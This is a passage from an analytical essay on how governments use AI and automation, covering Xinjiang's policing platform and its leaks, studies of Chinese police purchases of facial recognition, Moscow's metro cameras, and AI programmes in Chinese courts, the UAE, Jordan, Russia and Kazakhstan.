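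Experts disagreed about the rest. James Mulvenon, a specialist in classified Chinese documents, told the ICIJ that the platform substituted AI for human judgement, and called it a "cybernetic brain". Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to follow rules of the form "if a, then b", like the one about drivers and cars. For 2017, the Human Rights Watch account has better support, because it is based on the software itself and fits the bulletins. It still isn't certain, because the central system remained "largely a black box". The anthropologist Darren Byler saw signs in the Ürümqi files that the police were beginning to use more machine learning.

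Officials, not the software, decided how severe the consequences were. Xinjiang's party secretary, Chen Quanguo, told officials to "round up everyone who should be rounded up". In a handwritten note on Bulletin No. 14, Zhu Hailun, the region's top security official, asked local leaders to intensify their checks. If Chen and Zhu had ordered warning letters instead, the 24,412 people on the same list would have received letters.

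The supplier's engineers had some power over individuals, but not over the ruler. According to Kang, Landasoft's emails describe the engineers hurrying to fix a bug so that hundreds of people whom the system had classed as high-risk could go free. The victims had no way to punish the government for the mistake, and nothing in the emails Kang describes suggests that Landasoft used its position to demand anything from the authorities.

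### The Chinese government's denial

China's embassy in London called the China Cables "pure fabrication and fake news". It said that Xinjiang had vocational training centres to prevent terrorism, not detention camps, and that the region had gone three years without a terrorist attack. In 2025 the Xinjiang government told Kang that it uses surveillance technology against terrorism and crime, respects privacy and does not target any ethnic group. It added that Western countries use such technology too.

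Xinjiang had suffered deadly attacks, including the 2014 bombing of a market in Ürümqi. Detaining up to a million people would probably have disrupted some plots however the police had chosen whom to detain, so three years without an attack would not show that the platform had identified the right people. Because attackers are so rare, even a much better system would have flagged mostly harmless people.

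The leaked files are unlikely to be fabricated. Mulvenon found that the bulletins matched the format of classified Chinese documents, and relatives abroad recognised 18 names on the Aksu list. Kang (2025) explains in *How the AP uncovered US big tech's role* that reporters checked phone numbers and other details in more than 20,000 leaked Landasoft emails against public records. The leaks also describe much the same procedure, although they reached different organisations.

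The leaks are therefore strong evidence of how the system worked and how many people it affected in certain places. They cannot show how accurate the system was, because the checks mainly recorded whether officials had found and dealt with each person.

### What is known about 2025 and 2026

By 2018 and 2019, officials were using the platform's data beyond its original purpose, to screen applicants for police jobs and poverty relief and to pick model Party members, according to Human Rights Watch. A procurement document from January 2020 shows that CETC also built a system with the same name in Yinchuan, a city outside Xinjiang. A platform becomes harder to switch off as more offices use it, though the files don't show whether any office had lost the ability to work without it.

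There is much less evidence about the following years. In *Hardwired Repression*, a report for the research organisation C4ADS, Kondi (2026) writes that the authorities wound down the most visible camps around 2019 and 2020 and shifted towards forced labour. Kondi refers to the IJOP in the present tense, but the report's new evidence is about data centres, which Kondi found by searching some 420,000 local project records.

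In October 2024, a vocational school in Yanqi county signed a contract worth about $113,000 for one of these projects, a surveillance system with 15 face recognition terminals. The system follows another fixed rule, sending an alert with a photograph when a student breaks curfew. The contract shows that institutions in Xinjiang were still buying automated monitoring, though Kondi warns against drawing broader conclusions from such cases.

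In *Smart policing with Chinese characters* (2025), the journalists who run the blog NetAskari recall that police sometimes found them surprisingly quickly on reporting trips to Xinjiang and other sensitive areas. They also write that many regional officers used to lack the training to enter data properly. Their experience suggests that police can track visitors well, but it doesn't show how police now choose whom to detain. Newer models may have replaced the 2017 rules, and no comparable leak has shown how many people the system flags today or how often officers clear them.

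## Purchasing records and studies of AI in the security services

Leaks as detailed as those from Xinjiang are rare, but China's finance ministry keeps a database of government contracts that shows what equipment each police force bought and when. It doesn't show whether the equipment worked or whether anyone used it.

The economists Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) analysed this database in *AI-tocracy*, which has the same title as Cao, Li and Yue's study of censorship software. They searched almost 3 million contracts from 2013 to 2019 for those awarded to makers of facial recognition AI. Police and other security bodies issued 28,023 of these. In one, from August 2018, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that had to cover at least 30 million people.

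The count is probably high because it includes some "smart city" offices and identifies AI contracts by the firm that won them. Some of these contracts may have paid for more hardware than AI.

### Police buy after unrest

To see what prompted the purchases, the economists compared them with 9,267 protests, demands and threats that news outlets reported in China between 2014 and 2020. A rise in unrest of one standard deviation in a prefecture, or about 18 extra incidents, led the police there to sign roughly 0.7 more contracts in the next quarter, an increase of 0.2 standard deviations. The average prefecture had only 2.4 incidents a quarter, so the effect was small in most places.

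Purchases had barely risen before the unrest, and the increase that followed faded after a quarter, so the police seem to have been reacting to the unrest rather than preparing for it.

But a booming city might have both more disputes and more money for surveillance, so the economists also used the weather to predict unrest. On days when people were protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder helped predict whether a prefecture had unrest too, and police have no other obvious reason to buy facial recognition because of thunder. When the economists looked only at the unrest that the weather predicted, they found a larger effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. The size of this estimate depends on how the method randomly splits the data. Over 100 splits, the median estimate was 0.24, still slightly above the simple comparison.

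A year after buying AI, police forces were hiring fewer officers, and more of their recruits went into desk jobs. Xinjiang, by contrast, recruited heavily to go with its platform. Software can apparently replace some patrols in an ordinary city, but locking up a large part of the population still takes many people. The drop in hiring may also be an early sign of dependence, since a force with fewer patrol officers would find it harder to go back to policing without AI.

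### Whether facial recognition reduced later protest

Police buy AI where they expect trouble, so the cities with the most AI could have the most protests even if the AI prevented many of them. Beraja and colleagues instead asked whether weather that usually brings unrest brought less of it in places where the police had already bought more AI. In simplified form, they estimated

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather),

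with everything in standard deviations from the average. The number *c* shows how much the AI changes the effect of the weather. They found that *b* was about 0.92 and *c* about −0.23. One extra standard deviation of bad weather therefore adds 0.92 standard deviations of unrest in a prefecture with an average amount of police AI, but only 0.69 in a prefecture whose stock of AI is one standard deviation above average.

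This is a reduction of a quarter. The reduction was at least half where the police had bought many cameras as well as AI. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which suggests that people did not stay home because they saw the cameras.

AI bought by hospitals, schools and public banks made no clear difference either, so the result probably isn't just a sign that well-run cities are calmer. But the estimate is very uncertain. In its simplest version, the cut could be anything from almost nothing to about half.

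Reports of unrest could also have fallen because the police had become better at keeping protests out of the news. The economists found similar results for protests, demands and threats, which censors probably treat differently, so this explanation is less likely but still possible.

The economists also left out contracts that provincial and central governments had signed. In Xinjiang, the most repressive region, the provincial government signs almost 40% of the public security AI contracts, so the study describes ordinary policing in Chinese cities better than policing there. The evidence supports the conclusion that facial recognition made some protests less likely in the years before 2020. The economists do not claim that China owes its stability mainly to AI.

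### A workaround for a divided bureaucracy

The 28,023 contracts went to 1,095 firms, an average of about 26 each. With so many suppliers, Beijing could replace almost any one of them. A single city may have more trouble replacing a firm that built its databases if nobody else knows how they fit together. The contracts also helped the suppliers grow. Firms that won their first security contract after a period of unrest produced about ten more software products over the next two years, including products for commercial customers.

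Local forces bought their own systems, which left the central leadership with many separate collections of data. This was already a concern in 2017, when the retiring security chief, Meng Jianzhu, briefed China's top leaders on using AI to predict threats to social order, as Schwarck (2017) describes in *Behind the Golden Shield*. According to NetAskari, a campaign for "smart policing" that year helped push the fragmented provincial police bureaus to combine their records.

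Nine years later the bureaucracy is still fragmented. In a RAND report, *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus*, Rinaldi and Mei (2026) write that Xi Jinping has centralised political authority over internal security without unifying the agencies that carry it out. The party increasingly relies on "intelligentization", the official term for building AI into security and military work. Rinaldi and Mei call this "a workaround, not a restructuring". AI platforms are supposed to let the centre see more while the agencies underneath stay as they are. They warn that the effort to remove old vulnerabilities may create new ones.

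Suppose that a province has ten city police forces, and the chief of one stops recording protests because he hopes for promotion. A platform that combines data from all ten will show his city as calm. Officials in Beijing will then have data that looks complete, and less reason to send an inspector. An intruder or a corrupt official who gets into the platform can also reach the records of ten cities instead of one. China's Ministry of State Security has related worries about AI and warns that foreign spies could use it against the country, according to the translation blog post *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (Cowhig 2026).

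Soviet ministries helped stop OGAS because it threatened their control over their own figures. Chinese leaders have got further, perhaps because they let local forces buy and run their own systems first.

### What police have bought since language models arrived

Software that recognises faces and objects came first, and the security services gave it the same priority in their research. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, examined what China's police and military organisations publish about AI and found far more work on computer vision than on language or robotics.

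*The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, follows the purchases into the period of large language models. One of the best documents in it is a 2023 tender from Zhangjiang, a town in Shanghai's Pudong district, for software that would watch the town's camera feeds, spot illegally parked cars and raise an alarm when a crowd gathered. The software could pass the alarms up to the district's "City Brain", a control centre that tracks 150 indicators, from emergency calls to rubbish violations. The Chinese technology company Baidu was to build it.

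An officer can easily confirm from the video that a crowd has formed. But the software may not be able to distinguish a protest from a queue for concert tickets, and the tender doesn't specify which gatherings should trigger an alarm.

According to the tender, the system would also "automatically discover and intelligently enforce the law" against street vendors and badly parked bicycles. It is unclear whether the system issues fines without an officer. If it does, it is at the fourth degree of delegation, where software decides and acts alone. The offences are minor and the people who commit them have little power, so one would expect a government to try full automation here first.

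In 2025 many local police bureaus in China announced that they had added DeepSeek, a domestic language model, to their systems. The bureau in Weiyuan, a county in Gansu province, wrote that its version could analyse suspects' movements and the features of their vehicles to help decide where to send officers. A language model could be useful here even if it makes no predictions, because it lets an officer search several databases in ordinary Chinese. It could also give a confident wrong answer that the officer has no time to check.

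Automation has gone further in censorship, where AI now does much of the screening on Chinese platforms. But Ryan and colleagues looked at more than 100 job advertisements for content reviewers and found that companies still want people with "political acumen". The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). These reviewers also report the software's mistakes and teach it new slang. A company that dismissed them would save little money and might not notice for some time that its censorship was getting worse.

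AI models are particularly weak in languages with few speakers. DeepSeek and most other commercial models handle Uyghur and Tibetan too poorly for security work, and companies have little financial reason to improve them, so the Chinese state is paying for special models. In September 2025 the Tibet branch of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms company, sought a contractor to move a Tibetan language model onto Huawei servers.

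The need grew in 2026, when a law on ethnic unity took effect that forbids parents from teaching their children ideas "not conducive to" unity. A company was still advertising in 2025 for human reviewers who could read Tibetan and Uyghur, so it seems premature, at least for that year, to assume that the AI needed to enforce such rules already existed. Lopez and Ottinger (2026) observe in *AI and The Ethnic Unity Law* that some people make this assumption.

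### Patents, advertisements and confirmed use

Ryan and colleagues warn that some of the capabilities they describe may be marketing or propaganda. Police chiefs want to look modern to their superiors, so they have as much reason to exaggerate as vendors do.

Patents are weaker evidence still, because a proposal shows only what someone hopes to sell or build. China Media Project's *Chinese Surveillance Gets the AI Treatment* (2026) describes a patent for a system that would alert the police as soon as an incident began to develop. If it missed one, it would review the recordings to do better next time. That might work for street fights, which cameras often record, but it would work less well for protests that the police had prevented, because there would be no recordings to learn from. Companies and state institutions proposed several variations on the idea over the following year or so.

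Official claims of success also need caution. *AI-empowered safety* (Ji, 2026), an article in the state magazine *Beijing Review*, reports that criminal cases fell by 12.8% in 2025 and describes AI as a main driver of public safety. Without a comparison between places with more AI and places with less, the fall could equally be due to the economy, an ageing population or changes in how police record crime.

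The table below lists the uses roughly in order from best to least supported. The examples from Hangzhou, Jiujiang and the prison come from Ryan and colleagues.

| Use | Evidence | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Facial recognition | Thousands of contracts, a measured effect on unrest, and arrests such as that of a fugitive in Hangzhou, whom police caught within 17 minutes | How often it picks the wrong person |
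| Police drones | Police in Jiujiang report more than 560, covering 4,200 square kilometres | How much the software does without a pilot |
| Patrol robots | Photographs from a Beijing park in June 2026 and a Shenzhen street in August | Whether they do more than carry cameras and direct traffic |
| Language models | Announcements by police bureaus | Whether officers rely on the answers |
| Emotion detection | Reports that a prison in Guangzhou flagged angry faces at roll call, and vendors' advertisements | Whether the software recognises anger, and whether anger predicts anything |
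| Early warning from combined data | A patent and similar proposals | Whether anyone has built it |

Most of this fits the order that the theories predict, with identity matching and censorship coming before systems that try to read people's intentions. Emotion detection in prisons is the exception. The prison cannot easily tell whether the software was right, because an inmate it rated as angry who then did nothing may have been calm all along or may have calmed down after the psychologist arrived. But prisoners cannot retaliate when the software is wrong. If such systems are spreading, officials may care more about whether the people affected are powerless than about whether anyone can check the results.

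### Informants and party organisation

The political scientist Minxin Pei thinks that accounts like these overstate the role of technology. In *The Sentinel State* (2024), he argues that China's surveillance depends mainly on people and on the Communist Party's ability to organise them. The party has members in workplaces, universities and neighbourhoods. The police and other bodies recruit informants, keep lists of people they consider risky and have them watched. Most of this was in place before the cameras, and the party kept power through the 1990s with very little digital technology.

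Pei also argues that the party divides the work among several agencies and has its own committees coordinate them, so that no secret police chief becomes strong enough to threaten the leaders. This arrangement addresses the guardianship dilemma without AI, and it helps explain the fragmentation that Rinaldi and Mei describe. That fragmentation may partly protect the leaders, even though it looks inefficient. If so, a platform that gave one agency everyone's data would remove some of that protection.

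The evidence from Xinjiang largely supports Pei, since the platform there relied on an enormous number of officials. Still, technology can provide information that informants cannot easily supply. According to Ryan and colleagues, during the 2022 protests against China's Covid lockdowns, police traced people who had covered their faces and had no contact with officers, then went to their homes to warn them. Phone records may identify masked people in a crowd whom an informant would be unlikely to know.

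*AI-tocracy* and Pei also address different questions. *AI-tocracy* estimates how much difference extra facial recognition makes in a country that already has informants and party committees, while Pei asks which parts of the security system matter most overall. AI could prevent a quarter of weather-related unrest and still be a minor part of that system.

Pei's argument is fairly reassuring for the party, because a government that keeps its informants can carry on if its software fails and can check the software's output against their reports. It would become more vulnerable if, after years of apparently good results from the software, officials decided that informants were no longer worth the trouble.

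### Moscow's cameras

In Russia, much of the evidence consists of individual arrests, and court records describe one in detail. In August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. The police found pictures of this on Telegram. A week later they stopped him in the metro, and a court fined him for failing to notify the authorities of his demonstration.

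Glukhin argued that the police had used facial recognition twice, once to identify him from the pictures and again to find him underground. This was hard to prove because Russian law did not require the police to record their use of the technology. In *Glukhin v. Russia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights accepted his account, partly because the police had found him so quickly and the government did not explicitly deny using the technology. The court ruled that Russia had violated his rights to privacy and freedom of expression.

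The later detentions of protesters in the metro suggest that this was not an isolated case. In that case the police found a man who had already protested, but in the arrests before public holidays they stopped known protesters before they could protest again. Both practices require only a list of faces to look for, not software that can predict dissent. Without records of each search, a Russian judge or minister cannot easily find out whom the police have been looking for or how many innocent passengers they have stopped.

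Russia does not need foreign companies for the matching software. Beraja and colleagues cite a US government test in which Chinese and Russian firms held five of the top ten places for accuracy. Foreign suppliers therefore have less leverage over this part of the system, though the test did not cover chips or servers.

### What the Chinese army wants to automate

Police software mostly helps officers find people. China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army, are also interested in AI that helps decide whom to attack. The RAND paper *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 100 articles from 16 army-linked journals, dated January 2024 to July 2025.

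The main aim in this literature is a faster "kill chain", the series of steps from finding a target to destroying it. Researchers are working on nearly every step, with software to detect, classify and track targets and to predict what an enemy drone is about to do. Two writers from an air defence brigade describe a system like a taxi app. It would receive a list of targets, work out which weapons could hit each one and assign the strikes by itself.

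Current AI suits the early steps better than the later ones. It can recognise a ship in a picture, but Wang and colleagues argue that tactical decisions require a deeper understanding of the situation than existing models have. An army that relied on these models for tactical decisions might give its enemies new ways to deceive it.

The uses of AI that army units report are more modest than the ambitions described in journal articles. Several units say they already use AI to manage warehouses. In January 2026 state television reported that military researchers were testing software that would let one person control more than 200 drones. *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026) reports that two US congressional committees found purchasing records in which the army sought servers able to run the Chinese language models DeepSeek and Qwen for a command system.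 The records do not show which decisions, if any, the army would let the models make.

Chinese military writers worry about a shortage of data, hidden backdoors, commanders who know too little about AI, and "information cocoons", in which a system keeps showing people much the same information. The last worry is close to Harari's fear of a ruler who sees only what the algorithm selects. But Wang and colleagues found little discussion of political instability or of AI that acts outside human control.

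The paper also gives little sign that distrust of officers is a motive. The aims it describes are speed, scale and lower costs. It suggests that the army might one day use advanced AI to make up for its commanders' lack of ability, but it doesn't mention a lack of loyalty. But this is poor evidence of what Xi thinks, because an officer could hardly write in an army journal that machines should replace colleagues who might join a coup. Purchases of software to monitor officers' phones, travel and bank accounts would be better evidence.

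Automation could still reduce the number of people able to refuse an order, even if nobody buys it for that reason. If one operator controls 200 drones, the ruler has far fewer pilots to fear, but there are also fewer pilots who could stop that operator.

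## Official programmes to automate courts, ministries and the allocation of resources

Police and armies reveal little about the AI they use, but governments like to advertise AI in ministries and courts. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), a federation of seven hereditary monarchies on the Persian Gulf, probably has the most ambitious public target. In April 2026 its prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, announced that within two years half of the federal government's sectors and services would move to AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. The Dubai Media Office's announcement, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, gives the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making".

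### What counts as half of a government

Officials have described the target in different ways. In October the AI minister, Omar Al Olama, spoke of agents delivering half of federal services (Khalil, 2026, *عمر العلماء*). By late November the goal was to move half of operations, procedures and services to models "supported by" agentic AI (Ata, 2026, *UAE enlists nine technology companies to accelerate government-wide adoption of Agentic AI*). The November version is much easier to meet, because an office where clerks ask an agent to summarise files could count.

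The result also depends on whether the government counts services or transactions. Federal bodies completed more than 308 million digital transactions through 1,633 services in a year (Al Amir, 2026, *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils AI Cabinet adviser as new government season begins*). If ten of those services accounted for 80% of the transactions, the government could reach its target by automating 817 of the others, even though those 817 would handle less than a fifth of transactions.

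Emirati ministers and directors general have a reason to overcount their AI agents, because the government will judge them on how quickly they adopt the technology. They might, for example, call an ordinary online form an agent. KGB officers in London were under similar pressure when Moscow wanted signs of war, and they reported signs they did not believe in.

On 25 November the cabinet approved the programme's strategy and FedAI, a shared platform where ministries can get AI models and tools. *UAE's next AI leap* (Gokulan, 2026) reported that the government named the first 17 partner companies two days later. The strategy aims to train 80,000 federal employees and at least halve the time government operations take.

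It also promises to improve the quality and accuracy of government output by 90%. An office that already gets more than 53% of its cases right cannot literally do this, because its accuracy would have to exceed 100%. The government may mean 90% fewer errors, but to check that, it would need to know how many errors its offices make now.

Another target is to run at least 90% of the agentic systems on secure government infrastructure. This would keep most of the data under state control, although suppliers may still have leverage through updates and chips. The target also applies to the number of systems, regardless of their importance, so the remaining 10% could include one that every ministry uses.

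### What the first agents do

Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum attends national retreat* describes the first four federal agents. One helps staff buy goods and services, one checks data for tax audits, one finds information for customer service staff and one helps technicians fix computer problems. All four seem to assist employees, which puts them at the first or second degree of delegation, where software advises or flags cases. The prime minister's "autonomous" decision-making would be at the fourth degree.

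The official principle for the project's strategy and policy work is "human leads, AI enables", according to ANI's *UAE advances integration of agentic AI across Federal Government* (2026). Al Olama has also described a federal "control tower" that records what agents do and how they reach decisions, so that staff and other AI systems can audit them.

Staff could realistically check a sample. If agents handled half of the 308 million transactions and staff reviewed one in a thousand, they would have 154,000 to read. At ten minutes each, this would take about 15 full-time employees. They would soon notice a common error but would probably miss a rare one. If a corrupt official got an agent to approve 50 permits for friends, the sample would have about a 5% chance of including any of them.

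The people who run the control tower may not be very independent either. In June 2026 the UAE created a federal authority that combines AI oversight, digital government and data regulation. The AI minister leads the authority, which reports to the cabinet, according to Morgan Lewis' *UAE Establishes Federal Authority for Artificial Intelligence and Data* (2026). The minister who promotes the agents therefore also oversees them, while the cabinet judges ministers on how fast they adopt the agents.

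### Advice for the cabinet and drafts of the law

In September 2026 the UAE cabinet also approved an AI adviser made up of 32 specialised assistants. Al Amir reports that they will analyse policies and legislation, estimate their effects, recommend action and track whether officials carry out the cabinet's decisions.

The Emirati system comes closer than the other programmes to Harari's fear of an AI that controls what a ruler knows. It involves the lowest degree of delegation, because ministers can ignore its advice. But if they all read the same analysis, they may all miss the same mistake, and if the system reports that a decision has been carried out, they have less reason to phone the official responsible. Sejanus fell because Tiberius could still send orders through someone else. Ministers could do the same, because the Emirati system tracks orders but doesn't give them.

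The UAE brought AI into lawmaking even earlier, in April 2025, when the cabinet set up a Regulatory Intelligence Office to connect all federal and local laws with court rulings, government procedures and public services. According to Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid chairs UAE Cabinet meeting*, the system will track the daily effect of laws on people and the economy and regularly suggest changes. The cabinet's secretariat, the data company Presight and the consultancy PwC later wrote a white paper on the project, as Middle East AI News' *UAE unveils regulatory intelligence ecosystem whitepaper* (2026) reports.

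The government expects the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70%. If that means 70% less time, a law that now takes ten months could take as little as three. The system would save time on research, drafting, evaluation and enactment, the stages at which people might notice serious flaws in a proposed law.

Kulveit and colleagues warned that politicians could come to rely on AI to decide which laws to pass and to find out what the existing law is. The Emirati system is meant to help with both. Whether the cabinet comes to rely on it will depend on whether the cabinet keeps enough lawyers who can read the law without it.

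### Abu Dhabi's renewals, permits and investments

Abu Dhabi, the largest and richest of the seven emirates, has its own government and AI programme. It has budgeted 13 billion dirhams ($3.5 billion) to transform its digital services by 2027, according to *Abu Dhabi Invests $3.5 Billion in AI-Powered Government to Automate Public Services* (Rashid, 2026).

AutoGov, a feature of the government's TAMM app since October 2025, is the part that delegates most. It renews licences, pays bills and books routine health appointments. It does this "without being asked", according to Axios' *UAE's big bet on AI* (2026), but residents first have to switch it on. Ruba Al Hassan, an official at the department in charge, says a car owner then never needs to think about registration again. This puts AutoGov at the fourth degree of delegation, though only for people who agreed to it and for tasks where a mistake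 is usually easy to spot and reverse.

Consent is less clear in healthcare. Abu Dhabi's health information exchange held 3.5 billion clinical records by August 2025, and AI uses such records to estimate patients' risk of diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Doctors still decide on treatment. Patients can ask their provider to limit sharing, but Rashid found it unclear whether they can refuse AI analysis while still letting doctors use their records.

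TAMM could also give the rulers information that officials would rather hide. A resident can photograph a broken streetlight, and AI sends the report to the responsible body, which cannot close the case until the resident confirms the repair. This prevents officials from marking a job as done when it isn't, as some in Xinjiang did with their checks on villagers. It works because people have no reason to be afraid of complaining about a streetlight, but they would probably be more careful about complaining about a sheikh.

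A newer project in Abu Dhabi uses OpenAI's models to check applications for permits and certificates against government rules, starting with food imports (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*). The government first turns its regulations into a form that AI can read. The model then assesses an application and links each assessment to the rule behind it, and an official makes the final decision. The computing takes place in data centres inside the UAE.

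The link to a rule makes this system much easier to check than one that only gives a score. If the model rejects a cheese shipment because of its storage temperature, the official can read both the rule and the form. The official might still miss a rule that the model failed to apply, since nothing on the screen would point to it.

In the same week, Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's state investment fund, agreed to use OpenAI's models to look for investments and assess their risks. The models would advise here too, but a bad investment may go unnoticed for years, whereas an importer will complain within days about a wrongly rejected shipment.

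Other parts of the administration have started with routine tasks. Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement (2025) announced "predictive decision processing" for routine approvals and compliance checks, which could mean that software prepares the decisions or that it makes them. The department (2026) later chose procurement and human resources for the first phase of a back-office system.

Abu Dhabi seems to have avoided the rivalry between ministries that helped to stop OGAS in the Soviet Union. Al Hassan told Rashid that departments agree on a shared goal before talks begin and that "there is no more fighting". Money and the power to make departments take part both help. But an official speaking at a conference is unlikely to call her colleagues obstructive, and a system that renews car registrations threatens a ministry less than one that exposes its false production figures.

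### How much the UAE has to show for it

Most published results concern digital services in general. The federal government reports 92% satisfaction with its priority services, and in a survey by the communications firm Edelman, 86% of people in the UAE said they trusted the government to do the right thing. Both figures come from a country where criticising the government can be dangerous, and neither measures the agents' effect.

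*OpenAI deal to cut Abu Dhabi government processing times* (Essaid, 2026) reports that the OpenAI project is expected to cut approval times from days to minutes. Abu Dhabi could test this by sending half of the applications through the old procedure for a few months, then comparing the two groups on processing time and on how many decisions officials later had to correct.

ADNOC, Abu Dhabi's state oil company, reports more than 115 agents in its corporate services, 3,000 agentic models that employees built, and a usage rate of 80% over 90 days. Those figures are good evidence that people use the software but little evidence of whether the work got better, particularly in a country whose leaders have made adoption a measure of performance.

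### Courts, local offices and blacklists in China

China began automating parts of its courts years before the Emirati programme. Courts there use software to transcribe hearings, find similar cases, draft documents and warn judges whose planned sentence is far from the usual range. Rachel Stern, Benjamin Liebman and colleagues found in *Automating Fairness?* (2021) that the tools' data were incomplete and their algorithms often untested.

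The software is formally advisory, and the Supreme People's Court has told judges that AI may not decide cases for them, but its advice can be hard to reject. In 2022 the South China Morning Post reported on an article in which Xu Jianfeng, an official at the court, wrote that judges had to consult AI on every case and explain in writing if they rejected its recommendation. A judge who hears 300 cases a year and disagrees with one recommendation in ten would have to write 30 explanations, whereas agreeing takes no extra work. Warnings about unusual sentences can help judges, but their superiors can also use them to choose which decisions to check.

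Xu, an official who helped to build the system, wrote that it had cut judges' workload by more than a third. That figure measures time, not the quality of rulings. More uniform sentences would also be weak evidence that rulings had improved. If judges in one province used to give thieves between one and five years and now all give three, the rulings are more consistent, but three years may still be too harsh. Outsiders have also found such effects harder to study since 2021, because Chinese courts have published far fewer judgments.

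Large language models have since spread through the courts and local government. Shenzhen's courts introduced one in 2024 that helps judges with steps from filing a case to drafting the judgment. In February 2025 the city's Futian district announced 70 "AI digital employees", based on DeepSeek's model, that correct official documents and send residents' requests to the right office. Futian gives each one a human guardian who is responsible for its work. These tasks are convenient to automate because a clerk can quickly spot mistakes, such as a request about rubbish sent to the schools department.

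China's social credit system uses much less AI than is commonly believed. In *China's Social Credit Score – Untangling Myth from Reality* (2022), Vincent Brussee of the research institute MERICS explains that the government does not score every citizen. Some cities have tried points schemes, but most of the system consists of blacklists and regulators' records on companies, such as whether they pay taxes and follow safety rules.

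The best-known blacklist names people who ignore a court order to pay a debt. Once a court adds a debtor to the list, ticketing systems refuse to sell that person a plane or high-speed rail ticket. People make the decision, and software enforces it everywhere at once. The effect on the debtor is severe, but the software only has to check a name and an identity number against the list.

### A formula for cash payments in Jordan

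Jordan, where the king appoints the government, uses an algorithm to choose which poor families receive monthly cash payments under a programme that the World Bank helps to fund. According to Human Rights Watch's *Automated Neglect* (2023), the algorithm first excludes families on certain grounds, such as owning a car less than five years old. It then ranks the rest from least to most poor using 57 indicators, including their water and electricity use.

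Such a formula relies on indirect signs of poverty because many poor people work informally and have no payslips. But a family in a badly insulated house may use more electricity because it is poor, and the formula would then rank it as better off.

This is roughly the third degree of delegation, since the ranking largely determines who gets paid, although staff can verify the information and families can complain. Only wrongly rejected families are likely to complain, so complaints alone would make the formula look too strict even if it wrongly accepted families just as often.

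Jordan's formula also makes it harder for local officials to favour relatives, at little risk to the ruler. Politicians still decide how much money each ministry or province gets.

### Russia's draft register

Russian conscripts, like Chinese debtors and Jordanian families, can lose something because of an automated rule. Meduza's *Russia has shifted to a year-round conscription system* (2026) explains that any notice in the draft register triggers the automatic travel ban, even one asking a man to update his personal details. Men could once avoid the ban outside the two yearly draft periods, but the process now runs all year.

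The ban covers men aged 18 to 30 who are subject to conscription and have no deferment or exemption, according to IStories (2025). A group that helps conscientious objectors told the outlet that a banned man can appeal.

If a man summoned for conscription fails to report within 20 days, the law adds further restrictions. EUAA's *Delivery of conscription summonses* lists bans on taking out loans, driving, and registering property, vehicles or a business. Under the law as written, a taxi driver who doesn't report can lose his job without any official deciding that he should.

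Officials enforced the travel ban unevenly at first and hardly enforced the other restrictions, though Meduza saw signs of stricter enforcement in March 2026.

One likely reason for the difference is that a travel ban needs only one service to cooperate. According to the EUAA, border officers check the system for a summons and stop anyone who has one, while data on people entering Russia goes automatically to the conscription offices. A ban on loans requires the state to connect every bank to the system, and a ban on driving requires traffic police to stop the driver.

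With the register, officials no longer have to hand over a summons in person, a requirement that made the draft easy to avoid, as The Moscow Times notes. A man could stay away from home or perhaps bribe the messenger. Instead of the messenger, the state now depends on the accuracy of the database and on whoever can edit it.

### A vote for software in Kazakhstan

In October 2025 Samruk-Kazyna, the fund that owns much of Kazakhstan's state industry, presented an AI system called SKAI to the country's president as an independent board member "with voting rights", according to the fund's *First in the Region* (2025). SKAI runs on a Kazakh language model and analyses regulations, other documents and every board decision since 2008.

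The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Prime Minister Olzhas Bektenov Held a Meeting of the Board of Directors* confirms that SKAI took part in a meeting on Samruk-Kazyna's results for the first nine months of 2025. SKAI took part in six of the 21 meetings that the board held that year, according to the fund's annual report.

The vote's importance is uncertain. A draft share-listing document on the website of HKEX, the Hong Kong stock exchange, describes SKAI as an additional member "on a pilot basis". Samruk-Kazyna's *Board of Directors* reports that the board had eight members at the end of 2025, four of them independent. If SKAI has a ninth vote, it can change the result only when the other eight split evenly.

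Even then, SKAI might mainly benefit whoever maintains it. The four independent directors make up half of the eight-member board, but less than half if SKAI is counted as a ninth member. If the fund's managers can choose SKAI's documents and write its instructions, they may in effect have gained a vote. The software has no hold over the government, because the prime minister chairs the board and the state, which appointed SKAI, can presumably remove it.

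Fergana News asks whether the appointment is a publicity stunt. The label "independent board member" is probably one, since shareholders can normally question a director and hold them responsible. The advice could still be useful, because a system that has processed every decision since 2008 could show the board, for example, that it approved a similar pipeline in 2014 and lost money.

The fund has larger plans for AI below board level. The Prime Minister of Kazakhstan's *Kazakhstan Actively Introduces AI Solutions into Production Processes* reports that AI should take part in 70% of management decisions within two years. As in the UAE, a decision might count towards this target if a manager asks a chatbot one question about it. The fund has also told all its companies to raise their operating earnings by 5% in 2026 through AI, which gives them a reason to credit AI with any gain they make.

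### How far the predicted order holds

The theories and technical requirements suggested that rulers would automate licences and benefits fairly early, use AI mainly to advise on sentencing, and leave budgets and promotions until late. The programmes fall on the scale of delegation as follows.

| Programme | What the software does | What people still decide | Degree of delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
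| Emirati cabinet adviser | Analyses policy and recommends | Ministers decide | First |
| Abu Dhabi permit checks | Compares applications with rules | Officials decide | First |
| Chinese court AI | Finds cases, drafts, warns of unusual sentences | Judges decide, but may have to explain disagreement | First and second |
| Jordanian cash payments | Excludes and ranks families | Staff verify data and handle complaints | Roughly third |
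| AutoGov | Renews licences and pays bills | Residents consent in advance | Fourth |
| Chinese debtor blacklist | Blocks ticket sales | Courts choose whom to list | Fourth for the block |
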